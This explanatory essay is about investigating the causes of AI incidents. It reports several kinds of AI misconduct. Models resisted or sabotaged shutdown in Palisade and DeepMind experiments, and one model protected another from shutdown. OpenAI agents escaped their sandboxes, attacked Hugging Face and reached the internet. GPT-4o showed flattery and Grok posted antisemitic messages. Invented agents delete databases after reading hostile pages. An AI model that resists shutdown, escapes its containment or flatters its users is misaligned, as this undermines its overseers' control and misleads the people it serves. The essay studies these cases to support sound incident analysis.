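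The rollback could not show which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal (the score the model is trained to raise), which had kept flattery in check. One change added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Others involved memory and fresher data. To test this explanation, OpenAI would have to retrain the model with different combinations of the changes, and even three changes have eight combinations. OpenAI does not mention such an experiment in its account, so its explanation remains a plausible hypothesis.

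#### Grok's posts

xAI did report experiments. On 8 July 2025 its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's statement that a code change the night before had accidentally added old instructions to the system, where they stayed for 16 hours. xAI said it had conducted "multiple ablations and experiments", an ablation being a test in which researchers remove one component and see what changes. It blamed three instructions, which told Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

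This was the right kind of test, but the statement doesn't give the number of runs or the failure rates. Readers cannot tell whether each instruction was enough alone or whether the failure needed all three. PolitiFact pointed to a rival explanation, an instruction not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" that xAI had added to Grok's public system prompt over the preceding holiday weekend. The timing fits the later code change better, but the old instructions might have had this effect only in combination with the new one. Comparing all four combinations, as with the two web pages, could settle the question. xAI's repair does not help, because the company removed the old code and restructured the whole system at the same time.

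#### Reported resistance to shutdown

The most informative re-runs of the three are of an experiment rather than an incident. Palisade Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Its paper, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, reported that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. One explanation was that models value their own survival. In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind tested another explanation, that the instructions did not make clear whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority.

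Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro under each of several conditions:

| Condition | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown may come and that the model must allow it | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown takes priority | 100% |
| The same, and the model learns that a newer one will replace it | 100% |
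| Shutdown request arrives after the model has finished the problems | 100% |

The team counted any action other than immediate compliance as a failure, even looking at the files, so the 93% in the first row is not a rate of sabotage. With the warning alone, 16% of runs failed, and with the clear statement none did. By the earlier formula, the probability that the unclear instructions were necessary for a failure is at least about 0.97, after allowing for sampling error. However, the clearer text also made a second change, telling the model to keep issuing the command, because some runs had failed when the model tried to comply by doing nothing.

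These results show that clearer instructions prevent the behaviour in this setting, but not why the model resists without them. A commenter on the post argued that a model might recognise that staying on helps it reach its goals, yet give more weight to an explicit order. Such a model would also comply in the third and fourth rows. The last row distinguishes the explanations better, because a model that valued survival for its own sake would still have a reason to resist after finishing its task, whereas one that aimed only to finish it would not. Google DeepMind concluded that the setting provides little evidence for a survival drive, but did not rule out a mild one.

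Later results show how much the answer depends on the exact conditions. Palisade's clarified instructions reduced resistance in most models without ending it, but Grok 4's rate rose from 93% to 97%, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording and found it less effective than DeepMind's. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, the models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than in the user's message. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) suggests that most of the results for twelve of the models might count as evidence against widespread resistance.

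A cause that was necessary in one setting may be unnecessary in another. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found almost no sabotage for self-preservation once it removed language stressing the importance of the model's goal. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz used no such language, and Gemini 3 Flash still disabled a shutdown mechanism to protect another model.

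### Where re-runs fail

Investigators can re-run a retired model only if its developer has kept a copy and will let them use it. Testing the model's successor does not establish what the original would have done. Investigators may still be able to re-run the recorded commands, as Liu and Lu did with runs from 2024. This can show what the tools would have done without a faulty setting, but not what the model would have chosen after seeing a different result.

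The outside world is also hard to restore. An agent may have read a web page that has since changed, or sent an email that someone answered. Shah's demonstrations replace real tools with imitations, because a re-run that issues real refunds would cause new harm. If nobody recorded how a tool behaved during the incident, whoever builds the imitation has to guess some of its behavior.

A model may also behave differently in an imitation if it suspects a test. Google DeepMind used Gemini 2.5 Pro itself to classify the written reasoning from the runs that failed, and people checked a sample of the results. In 33% of those runs, the reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. With the advance warning, the share rose to 89%. Some apparent resistance may therefore have been an attempt to solve a puzzle. In an incident investigation, the same suspicion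 could make a model unusually careful and hide a failure that occurs in ordinary use. If the unchanged case never reproduces the failure, investigators cannot tell whether the failure is rare or the re-run is unconvincing.

Investigators cannot re-run organisational causes. Before the GPT-4o update, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway, because its other evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and later said it would add one. The implied counterfactual, that such a test would have stopped the release, meets several of the criteria. The change is small, the prediction is short-term, and OpenAI already had researchers working on related problems. The company might well have given a measured result more weight than the testers' vague impression.

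But OpenAI treated such results more as a measure of progress than as grounds for blocking a release, so a bad score might not have stopped this one. The missing test is also a convenient explanation, because adding a test is easier than changing how the company weighs warnings against popularity with users. To judge between the two explanations, an investigator would want to know what happened at earlier releases when a behavioural test gave a poor result.

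## Comparing the incident with similar cases

Investigators cannot test every possible cause by re-running an incident. They cannot go back and give a company a human reviewer to see whether its database would have survived, but they can look for a similar company that had a reviewer. Such comparisons are among the oldest ways of drawing causal conclusions from a few cases, and they are easy to get wrong.

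### Mill's methods and the designs built on them

In 1843 the philosopher John Stuart Mill published a set of rules for finding causes by comparison, two of which underlie most small-n work. Both work by elimination. The *method of difference* compares a case in which the outcome occurred with one in which it did not, and rules out everything the two share. If they differ in only one respect, that respect is the cause or an indispensable part of it. The *method of agreement* compares cases that share the outcome, and rules out any circumstance that is not common to all of them. If they have only one other circumstance in common, that circumstance is the cause.

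Real cases never match this neatly, so social scientists use looser versions. A most-similar design follows the method of difference, and a most-different design follows the method of agreement. Gisselquist (2014) explains in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* that researchers originally used most-different designs to compare the behaviour of people or groups in very different countries, to rule out country-level explanations. Similarly, if agents built on models from several developers all fail in the same way, the failure does not require a quirk of one developer's model. However, Sekhon, in *Quality Meets Quantity*, matches the two labels to Mill's methods the other way round, so readers should check what a study held constant.

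Mill thought the method of difference belonged in the laboratory, where an experimenter can add the suspected cause to known circumstances and take it away again. He ridiculed people who applied it to the prosperity of nations. Re-running an agent from a recorded state comes close to such a laboratory experiment, but comparing two companies does not, because they always differ in more than one way.

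### One more case

In another invented example, four companies use the same model as a coding agent. An agent with broad permissions can delete any of its company's databases, while one with narrow permissions can delete only its current project's databases.

| Company | Permissions | Human review of commands | Instructions | Customer data lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Broad | No | Vague | Yes |
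| B | Broad | No | Precise | Yes |
| C | Broad | Yes | Vague | No |
| D | Narrow | No | Vague | No |

Suppose the investigators know only about A, B and C. A and B both lost data although their instructions differed, so the method of agreement rules out vague instructions. A and C differ only in human review, so the method of difference points to the lack of review. The two companies without review lost data and the one with review did not, so the investigators might well recommend that every company hire reviewers.

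Then the investigators learn about D, which had no review and lost nothing. D differs from A only in its permissions, so the method of difference now points to A's broad permissions as a cause. If the investigators had found D before C, they might have blamed permissions and never considered review.

A loss may require both broad permissions and a lack of review, which would explain the outcomes at all four companies. But D may just have been lucky, or it may have had a safeguard missing from the table, such as a second password for deletions.

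### How often a match is a coincidence

The example has only three factors, but investigators of a real incident could list dozens. Suppose they compare four cases on 20 yes-or-no factors, none of which has anything to do with the failure. If each factor is equally likely to be present or absent, the chance that a given factor is present in exactly the cases that failed is (1/2)⁴, or 1/16. The chance that at least one of the 20 matches perfectly is

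1 − (15/16)²⁰ ≈ 0.72

The investigators would therefore find a perfect but meaningless match almost three times in four. The chance falls as they add cases:

| Cases compared | Chance of at least one meaningless match among 20 factors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 99.7% |
| 4 | 72% |
| 6 | 27% |
| 8 | 7.5% |
| 9 | 3.8% |

It takes nine cases to bring the chance below 5%. Even nine is optimistic, because investigators may also notice factors that are *absent* in exactly the cases that failed. Counting those raises the chance for four cases to 93%.

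A longer list of factors requires only a few more cases. With 100 factors instead of 20, eleven cases are enough to bring the chance of a meaningless match below 5% on the original count. Real factors also tend to occur together. For example, a company that gives its agent broad permissions may also skip reviews and write vague instructions. This leaves fewer independent chances for a coincidental match, but related factors may then match as a group, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

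The easiest way to guard against chance matches is to name the suspected factor before looking at the other cases. A single irrelevant factor chosen in advance matches four cases by chance only one time in 16.

### What the methods assume

*Small N's and big conclusions* (Lieberson, 1991) identifies four assumptions that researchers make when they apply Mill's methods to a few cases. They assume that causes are deterministic (the same cause always has the same effect), that measurements contain no errors, that the outcome has only one cause, and that causes do not interact. Lieberson considers these assumptions inappropriate for most social processes, and they fit AI deployments no better.

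Language models do not behave deterministically in practice. In the earlier re-run example, a hostile web page led the agent to delete the database in 40 of 100 runs. If agents at three companies each read that page once, there is a 94% chance that at least one will not delete its database. An investigator using the method of difference could then wrongly rule out the page as a cause.

Measurement errors are also likely. Company C may say that a person reviewed every command when that person approved them all without reading them. There may also be more than one cause. If B lost its data because of an employee's faulty script, we can't use the fact that B's instructions were precise to judge whether vague instructions caused the loss at A. And if a loss requires both broad permissions and a lack of review, the causes interact, so comparing any one pair of companies gives only part of the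 explanation.

The methods also require the true cause to be among the factors compared, which Gisselquist calls a big assumption.

Seawright's *Beyond Mill* states the difficulty with pairs more precisely. To learn whether review would have saved A's data, investigators need to know what would have happened at A with review. They observe C with review instead. The comparison gives the right answer only if A, with review, would have had the same outcome as C. This would be true if the companies did not differ in any other way that mattered, or if their other differences happened to cancel out.

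Seawright tests such assumptions on two conservative American billionaires, David Koch and John Menard Jr. Koch's political views received far more public attention and defence than Menard's. One possible reason is that Menard owned a chain of home-improvement shops that customers could boycott, while Koch's companies sold mostly to other industries. But the men also differed in family background, social circles and charitable giving, and nobody knows the direction of each difference's effect. Claiming that these differences mattered less than the risk of a boycott assumes much of the answer. Seawright adds that even a comparison of identical twins would leave room for doubt.

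Investigators of AI systems have an advantage when comparing cases because two copies of the same model with the same settings can be practically identical. This removes one large source of differences between cases, but the companies using the model may still differ.

### Evidence from inside each case

The best reply to these criticisms is that a comparison need not support the causal conclusion on its own. Seawright wants that support to come from evidence within each case. Comparison would then help researchers define the outcome, find out whether the same mechanism operates elsewhere, and develop theories of why a cause has different effects in different places.

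For the four companies, this means reading the logs of C and D. Suppose D's log shows that the agent tried to delete a customer database outside its project and the system blocked it. In that case, narrow permissions prevented a loss, and D had a near miss. If the agent never tried, the permissions did not prevent a loss at D, and the contrast with A is no evidence that they mattered. At C, investigators should check whether the reviewer ever rejected a dangerous command. They would probably learn more from these two checks than from adding several rows to the table.

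The comparison is still useful, because without D they might not have thought to look for a refused command. Gisselquist argues that comparing even two cases can also refute a claim that some condition is necessary. Seawright doubts that a comparison can rule out any explanation, since the true relationship may be probabilistic or depend on other conditions. The disagreement is smaller than it looks. If the table is accurate, B's loss refutes the claim that data loss happens *only* under vague instructions, but not the claim that vague instructions make a loss more likely.

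### Similar accidents with different causes

Two incidents may look alike only because the available descriptions are brief. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues) notes that the database has several entries for accidents involving the same vehicle models and driving systems, and that their causes can differ. In one example, a Tesla allegedly in self-driving mode braked suddenly and caused a pileup in a tunnel. In another, Tesla's Autopilot mistook the Moon for a yellow traffic light, according to the title of the database entry.

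These incidents might have identical rows in a table that recorded only the manufacturer, the type of system and whether it responded wrongly to the road. Investigators using the method of agreement would then look for a shared cause. But the Moon can hardly have made the car brake in the tunnel, so the incidents probably had different immediate causes. They might still share a broader cause, such as poor object recognition, but that explanation is too general to help an engineer repair much.

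Paeth and colleagues find that reports of such accidents often lack the technical details that would distinguish them, so investigations group them together. Even short descriptions can introduce errors. Their article describes the Moon incident as the misidentification of a stop sign, which does not match the entry's title. The error does not affect their argument, but it would put a wrong value in a table with a column for the misidentified object.

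The database's editors have proposed treating an incident as a "variant" of a known one if it involves the same systems, similar harms and the same causative factors. This would make repeated failures easier to record. However, investigators need evidence from inside both cases before they can say the causes are the same.

### Comparing only failures

Investigators who start with one failure naturally look for others, and Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, explains why this can mislead them. Researchers who studied fast-growing economies, such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, noticed that the governments there tightly controlled workers and unions. Many concluded that repressing labour helped economies grow. Geddes scored developing countries on labour repression and compared the scores with their growth between 1960 and 1982. Among seven East Asian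 countries, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. In a much wider sample, where slow-growing countries had repressed labour as often as fast-growing ones, it accounted for 7%, and the relationship was slightly negative.

To interpret a feature that several failures share, investigators need to know how common it is among deployments that did not fail. For example, three incidents discussed earlier all followed a change by the company. The Tempe crash came after Uber changed its crews, GPT-4o's flattery came after a model update, and Grok's antisemitic posts came after a code change. The systems have little in common, so an investigator using a most-different comparison might conclude that a recent change caused the failures. But AI companies change their systems often. If 90% of deployments have had a recent change, three chosen at random will all have had one 73% of the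 time. If only 10% have, that will happen 0.1% of the time.

The choice of an end date can mislead in a similar way. The economist Albert Hirschman suggested that inflation in Chile would come under control as rival groups learned that their struggle was futile. His study ended in 1961, after two years of unusually low inflation. Geddes extended the inflation data to 1972 and found no sign that the groups had learned this. A company that declares a repair successful after two quiet months may be making the same error, especially if failures used to come in bursts.

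Choosing only failures is still reasonable for testing necessary conditions, as Dion (2011) argues in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados*, the Portuguese translation of a 1998 article. To test the claim that agents delete customer data only where nobody reviews their commands, an investigator would collect losses of this kind and look for one that occurred despite proper review. Companies that had no reviewers and lost no data are irrelevant, because the claim does not imply that a lack of review always leads to a loss.

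As with the but-for test, a condition can pass this test without mattering much. Electricity would pass, for example, because every deletion by an agent required it. To tell an important condition from one that is nearly always present, investigators still need the comparison with deployments that did not fail.

A dispute about revolutions shows how much the result of a comparison depends on the exact claim being tested. The sociologist Theda Skocpol argued that foreign threats helped cause the revolutions in France, Russia and China. Geddes tested this on Latin American countries that had the social structure Skocpol's theory required, counting a country as threatened if it had lost a war and been invaded or lost territory.

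| | Revolution | No revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Defeated in war, with invasion or loss of territory | 1 | 7 |
| No such defeat in the previous 20 years | 2 | All others |

Geddes thought these results cast doubt on Skocpol's argument, partly because seven defeats had not led to revolution. Dion replies that those seven cases do not matter if Skocpol meant that a threat was necessary for revolution. The two revolutions without a defeat would then count against the theory, unless milder threats had preceded them.

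Sekhon instead asks whether threats made revolution more likely. One in eight defeats led to revolution. For comparison, Sekhon takes the four countries that appear nowhere else in the table and divides their history into 20-year periods, which gives about 34 periods with neither a defeat nor a revolution. Adding the two revolutions that happened without a defeat gives a rate of about one in 18. The difference only slightly favours Skocpol, because if the three revolutions had fallen at random among these 44 or so observations, at least one would have followed a defeat about 46% of the time.

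An incident report should state whether the suspected cause always leads to the failure, is necessary for it, or makes it more likely, because the same few cases may refute one of these claims and support another.

### Choosing cases that did not fail

Almost all AI deployments have avoided the failure under investigation, so investigators need a rule for choosing which ones to compare. *The Possibility Principle* (Mahoney and Goertz, 2004) advises researchers to choose only negative cases, those where the outcome did not occur, in which it was possible. A chatbot with no access to a database cannot delete one, so its clean record doesn't show how to prevent deletions. If investigators compared an agent that deleted a database with a thousand such chatbots, every feature that the agent has and the chatbots lack would look like a cause.

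The investigators need some theory of the failure to decide whether it was possible at a given company, which can make their reasoning circular. If they had assumed that customer data could be lost only under broad permissions, they would have excluded D, the company that first made them suspect permissions. They should judge whether a loss was possible on grounds other than the factor they are testing. D qualifies as a comparison case because its agent could delete the databases of its own project, which might hold customer data.

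The principle also works best when outcomes are either possible or impossible. *Negative Case Selection* describes it as less useful for theories about probabilities. A language model with the right tools might do almost anything on rare occasions, so investigators will have to set a threshold for including cases. For example, they could include only agents that handled deletion tasks on systems with live data.

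Choosing cases at random works poorly when there are only a few. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, simulated 500 random samples of five cases each from a population whose average was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The sample averages had a standard deviation of 0.128, so about a third of them would differ from the true average by more than that. For samples of 1,000 cases, the standard deviation was 0.009. They therefore recommend deliberate selection and describe seven strategies. The examples in the table apply the strategies to data loss.

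| Strategy | Cases to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Cases that fit a known pattern, to check the mechanism | A loss under broad permissions without review |
| Diverse | Cases that cover the range of a factor or outcome | One company at each level of permissions |
| Extreme | Cases with unusual values, to look for possible causes | The largest loss on record |
| Deviant | Cases that depart from the pattern, to find new explanations | A loss despite narrow permissions and careful review |
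| Influential | Cases that strongly affect a statistical result, to check them | The one company that accounts for a trend in a survey |
| Most similar | Cases alike except in the suspected cause or the outcome | Two companies with the same agent and task, only one of which lost data |
| Most different | Cases unlike except in the suspected cause and the outcome | A coding agent and a booking agent that both deleted records |

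An incident team already has its main case and mostly needs to choose what to compare it with. A most-similar company that avoided the failure is usually the best first comparison, because it suggests specific differences to look for in the logs. A deviant case is a good next choice because it is the most likely to expose a mistake in the explanation.

Researchers can match cases only on characteristics that someone has measured. Seawright and Gerring demonstrate statistical matching with a deliberately crude model, based on countries' legal traditions and the latitude of their capitals, which pairs Costa Rica with Benin. They also warn that their methods do not work when researchers know little about the wider population. Outsiders studying AI failures are often in this position because they rarely have a list of a model's deployments and public databases cover incidents unevenly.

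### Qualitative comparative analysis

When there are too many cases to compare by eye but too few for regression, researchers can use qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), which the sociologist Charles Ragin introduced in 1987. The researcher lists every combination of conditions, records the outcome of each, and simplifies the result using Boolean algebra (the algebra of "and", "or" and "not"). In the example of the four companies, A and B both lost data and differ only in their instructions, so the researcher drops the instructions and is left with "broad permissions *and* no review" as the combination associated with data loss.

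QCA can therefore handle causes that interact and find several separate routes to the same outcome. This improves on Mill's methods, but QCA needs enough cases to fill the combinations of conditions. Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, and the four companies cover only half of them. Ten conditions have 1,024. The researcher has to leave out the combinations that have no cases or assume what would have happened in them.

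With so few cases, a single error can also change the answer. Suppose B did have a reviewer, who approved every command without reading it, and the investigators correct B's entry for human review to "yes". The analysis now gives two routes to data loss. One is broad permissions with no review and vague instructions. The other is broad permissions with review and *precise* instructions, which makes precise instructions look dangerous. The corrected table is no better than the original, because it treats a reviewer who read nothing the same as a careful one.

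*Taking Terminology and Timing Seriously* (Blatter, 2012) compares the results of QCA to a list of ingredients, which process tracing can turn into a recipe by showing when and how the conditions worked together. At B, the approval log might show that the reviewer had accepted hundreds of commands within a second of receiving each one. The investigators could then explain the loss without attributing it to the precise instructions, and would know to check how carefully C's reviewer had worked.

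## Carrying a lesson beyond the case, and learning from near misses

Investigators who have explained one incident can tell the company what to repair. Whether other companies should make the same repair depends on their systems, which nobody has investigated. Generalizing from the cause of one incident to advice for other companies is usually the weakest step in an investigation.

A lesson meant for other cases needs to state a mechanism, because without one nobody can tell which similarities between two systems matter. It also needs scope conditions, so that readers know whether it applies to their case. It should include a prediction about other cases that could turn out to be false.

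Estimating the risk of unseen failures requires assumptions about how they arise, even when more incidents are collected. Suppose a database holds 50 incidents, and 20 of them are the only ones of their kind. The standard Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind at 20 in 50, or 40%. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2019) proves that no method can reliably estimate this chance to within a small percentage of its true value for every possible distribution of events. The assumptions in the proof concern the shape of the distribution, which is hard to check with few incidents. A mechanism is also an assumption, but investigators can check it against evidence from inside the case.

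### Two lessons from the Tempe crash

The Tempe crash could support either of the lessons in this table.

| | Over-broad | Well-scoped |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson | Human supervision does not make automated systems safe | If software leaves emergencies to a lone operator, the company should check the operator's attention during the drive |
| Mechanism | None given | People stop watching a system that seldom needs them, and nothing else acts in their place |
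| Where it applies | Everywhere | Systems that seldom fail, need a person to step in within seconds, and have no other safeguard switched on |
| What would count against it | Unclear | Operators whom nobody checks look away no more often than those whom someone does |

The over-broad lesson goes far beyond the evidence, because one operator's failure to watch the road under one company's arrangements is little evidence about supervision in a power station or a hospital. The well-scoped lesson could still be wrong, since the evidence for its mechanism comes more from general research on attention than from the crash, but another company could test it with its own recordings.

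Knowing the mechanism also helps investigators decide how much of the lesson applies to a different kind of system. A person who approves a coding agent's commands may stop reading them carefully after hundreds of harmless ones, just as a driver may stop watching the road. But the reviewer does not have to react within seconds, so a mandatory pause before each approval might help the reviewer, though it would be useless to a driver.

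A lesson can also be too narrow. "Uber should not have run its March 2018 software with one operator on that road" is probably true but doesn't help anyone else. To broaden it, investigators can drop conditions that played no part in the mechanism, such as the make of the car, and keep those that did, such as the disabled emergency braking.

### When the developer replaces the model

Lessons about a model's behaviour may not apply to its successor. Palisade's clearer instructions, for example, reduced resistance to shutdown in most of the models it tested but not in Grok 4. A company that changes models every few months has to retest such lessons each time.

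Investigators can re-run an incident with a new model fairly easily if they have kept the incident's recorded state. Suppose the old model deleted the customer database in 40 of 100 re-runs and the new one in none of 100. That is a real improvement, but the new model's true deletion rate could still be as high as about 3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), which would mean about 300 deletions over 10,000 similar sessions.

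Lessons about permissions depend less on the model. If an account lacks permission to delete the database, no model can delete it through that account, whether it misreads a request or follows an attacker's text. Lessons about supervision may also last longer, because companies change their habits more slowly than their software. Uber's failure to review its recordings would have been risky with any driving system that relied on an attentive operator.

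However, a more capable model may get past a barrier that stopped an earlier one. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first of the company's models to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model with suitable tools and access can find new security flaws by itself and turn them into attacks on many well-defended systems. Supervision that relies on a model's written reasoning also gets weaker as models learn to do more without writing their reasoning out.

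Giving an agent only the access its task requires should therefore remain good advice through several changes of model, because it limits the damage whatever the agent tries. A finding that a particular test environment is secure, however, needs to be rechecked with every model. These conclusions come from reasoning about how the safeguards work, not from data on how long either kind of lesson has lasted.

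### Learning from samples of one or fewer

Organisations had to learn from rare events long before AI. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two strategies for doing so.

One way to learn more from a single event is to record more aspects of what happened, ask people with different interests to interpret it, and study the decisions along the way as well as the final outcome. In the Tempe case, Uber could have studied the effects of its decision to remove the second operator for five months before anyone died. It might have found, for instance, that lone operators recorded fewer unusual events or looked away more often.

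The other strategy is to simulate experience. A *near-history* is an event that almost happened, such as a collision that two aircraft narrowly avoided. A *hypothetical history* is a sequence of events that did not happen but plausibly could have, which analysts work out from what they know of the system. Both treat the actual outcome as one of many that the same circumstances could have produced, because an organisation that learns only from what happened gives too much weight to chance.

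Investigators can re-run an AI agent to produce hypothetical histories and count their outcomes. If the agent deletes the database in 40 of 100 runs from the same recorded state, that state was dangerous even if the original session ended harmlessly.

March and colleagues also distinguish reliable learning from valid learning. Learning is reliable when it produces an interpretation that is public, stable and shared within the organisation. It is valid when the interpretation helps the organisation understand, predict and control its surroundings. The two can conflict. If a company's staff all agree that a wrong label caused the deletion, the company can correct its labels everywhere, but staff may then overlook evidence that vague instructions were to blame. If each team keeps its own explanation, the correct one is more likely to survive, but the company may never act on it.

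The paper offers a framework with examples. It does not test which strategy works better or claim that either guarantees valid knowledge. One practical compromise is to act on the leading explanation while keeping a written list of rival explanations and of the evidence that would reopen the question.

### Why a near miss can look like proof of safety

An avoided collision can support opposite conclusions, because it shows both that the danger was real and that the aircraft escaped it. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that managers tend to judge a near miss as a success and feel safer afterwards, even if luck prevented the failure.

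In one experiment, participants judged the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the manager about as highly when the mission escaped failure by luck as when it succeeded, and much lower when it failed.

In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to keep driving through dangerous weather. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same failure data, but the group that also read a paragraph of near-miss information took the risk more often. The researchers therefore attribute the difference to how dangerous the situation felt rather than to the stated risk.

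How people interpret a near miss seems to affect how cautious they are afterwards. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes the abstract of a later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin on hazards such as hurricanes. It reports that people who saw near misses as disasters that did not occur underestimated later dangers and made riskier decisions, while those who saw them as disasters that almost happened took more precautions.

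Gambling research has found a similar effect. *On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near‐misses* reports two wheel-of-fortune experiments, with 51 and 104 participants. People rated themselves luckier when the wheel stopped close to a major penalty and less lucky when it stopped close to the jackpot, although they had won and lost nothing in either case. The samples are small, and feeling lucky at a game is very different from deciding whether to shut down a server.

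A wheel has no memory, so a near miss says nothing about the next spin. An AI near miss does carry information, and some of it really is reassuring. In an invented example, a company is unsure about two things:

- **How often its agent attempts a forbidden deletion.** The rate could be 1 in 100 sessions or 1 in 10,000, and the company considers these equally likely.
- **How often an attempt gets past the safeguard.** It could be 1 in 100 or 1 in 2, again equally likely.

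On average, this gives a risk of about 1.3 deletions per 1,000 sessions. Then the agent makes one attempt in its first 100 sessions, and the safeguard stops it. This raises the probability that the safeguard is the strong one from 50% to 66%, but it also raises the probability that attempts are frequent from 50% to 97%, so the combined risk increases to about 1.7 per 1,000. A manager who noticed only that the safeguard had worked would wrongly conclude that the risk had fallen to about 0.9 per 1,000.

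With other starting estimates, the risk could fall. For example, if the company already knew how often the agent made such attempts, seeing one blocked would lower its estimate of the risk. A near-miss report should therefore cover how surprising the attempt was and whether a safeguard or luck stopped it.

### Do investigations prevent recurrence?

Aviation offers the most encouraging evidence. Accident boards investigate crashes in public, and since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system for American pilots and controllers to report their own mistakes. Flying has become much safer over that time. But aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved, so the long-term trend cannot show how much of the gain came from investigations or reports.

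In a closer test, Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley used data from 1990 to 2007 to compare each American airline's accidents with its earlier experience. Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in a recognised category that had already caused accidents (Claims Journal, *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed*, 2015). They did not seem to learn from other near misses.

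The study links experience to later accidents, which most research on investigations does not do. Comparing each airline with itself also removes differences between airlines that stay constant over time. But chance can still look like learning, because an airline that has just had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, whatever it does. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the investigation from the effects of everything else an airline does after a crash.

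The researchers also cite Southwest Flight 1455 to illustrate how a risky practice becomes normal when nothing bad seems to follow from it. In March 2000, the plane approached Burbank, California, too fast and too steeply, and crashed through a metal blast fence at the end of the runway. Some near misses leave even less to learn from. According to LSE's *Book Review* of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls*, a study of flight safety investigators, a controller who almost confuses two call signs may never realise it or leave any trace.

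Experience in hospitals warns that investigating an error may not prevent it from recurring. Many hospitals investigate serious errors by "root cause analysis", a structured search for underlying causes that ends in recommendations. In 2017, Kellogg and colleagues reviewed 302 such analyses from one American medical centre. The most common remedies were training, changes to a process and reminders of existing policy, and several types of event recurred despite repeated analyses. A year later, Hibbert and colleagues graded 1,137 recommendations from 227 analyses in the Australian state of Victoria. They rated only 8% as strong and 48% as weak. Strong remedies typically change equipment or design to make the error difficult, while weak ones ask people to be more careful.

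These studies are good evidence that many hospitals' investigations end in weak remedies, but weaker evidence that the investigations fail to prevent harm. The grades measure the type of recommendation, not its results, and an error can recur even as it becomes less common. Neither study shows what would have happened without the investigations.

The evidence suggests that organisations can learn from rare failures, particularly when the danger is familiar, but that investigating a failure is not enough to guarantee it. For AI, even the basic data are missing. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for tracking near misses, although mature high-risk industries have them, and they warn that collecting incidents does not by itself reduce risk. A company can still avoid the hospitals' most common mistake, choosing weak remedies. After the database deletion, that would mean removing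 the agent's power to delete production data, a strong remedy, rather than just reminding employees to write clearer requests.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI had to test its own lessons within weeks. In July 2026, its agents began attacking Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that thousands of agents escaped their closed environment and hundreds took part in the attack.

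On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks, which Kahn dates to late July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked the company's new safeguards to the July incident and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was tightening isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems. Remedies of this kind should outlast a single model.

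On 9 September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) listed stronger isolation and wider monitoring among the safeguards OpenAI had put in place. Eleven days later, an agent in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to have no live access and sent questions to a public chatbot.

OpenAI's published account describes no resulting damage, so the September event looks like a near miss, but that classification is provisional. Kahn notes that the research group Transluce had found signs that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange the same weekend, and that OpenAI had not responded to questions about it.

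The August remedies implied that agents in isolated environments would stay off the internet, and that prediction failed. OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the training was safe, had also assumed that monitoring would detect any agent that got through, and that assumption held. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that monitors flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Yet the run continued for about two and a half hours. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) adds that an automatic shutdown should have ended the run but failed.

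Kahn rightly concludes that the August measures were insufficient. They may still have helped, since nobody knows how long the agent would have gone unnoticed without the expanded monitoring.

The two events also show how hard it is to set scope conditions. The July agents were taking a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. An investigator might reasonably have limited the lesson to tests of that kind. That limit would have been too narrow, because the September agent was doing an ordinary search task.

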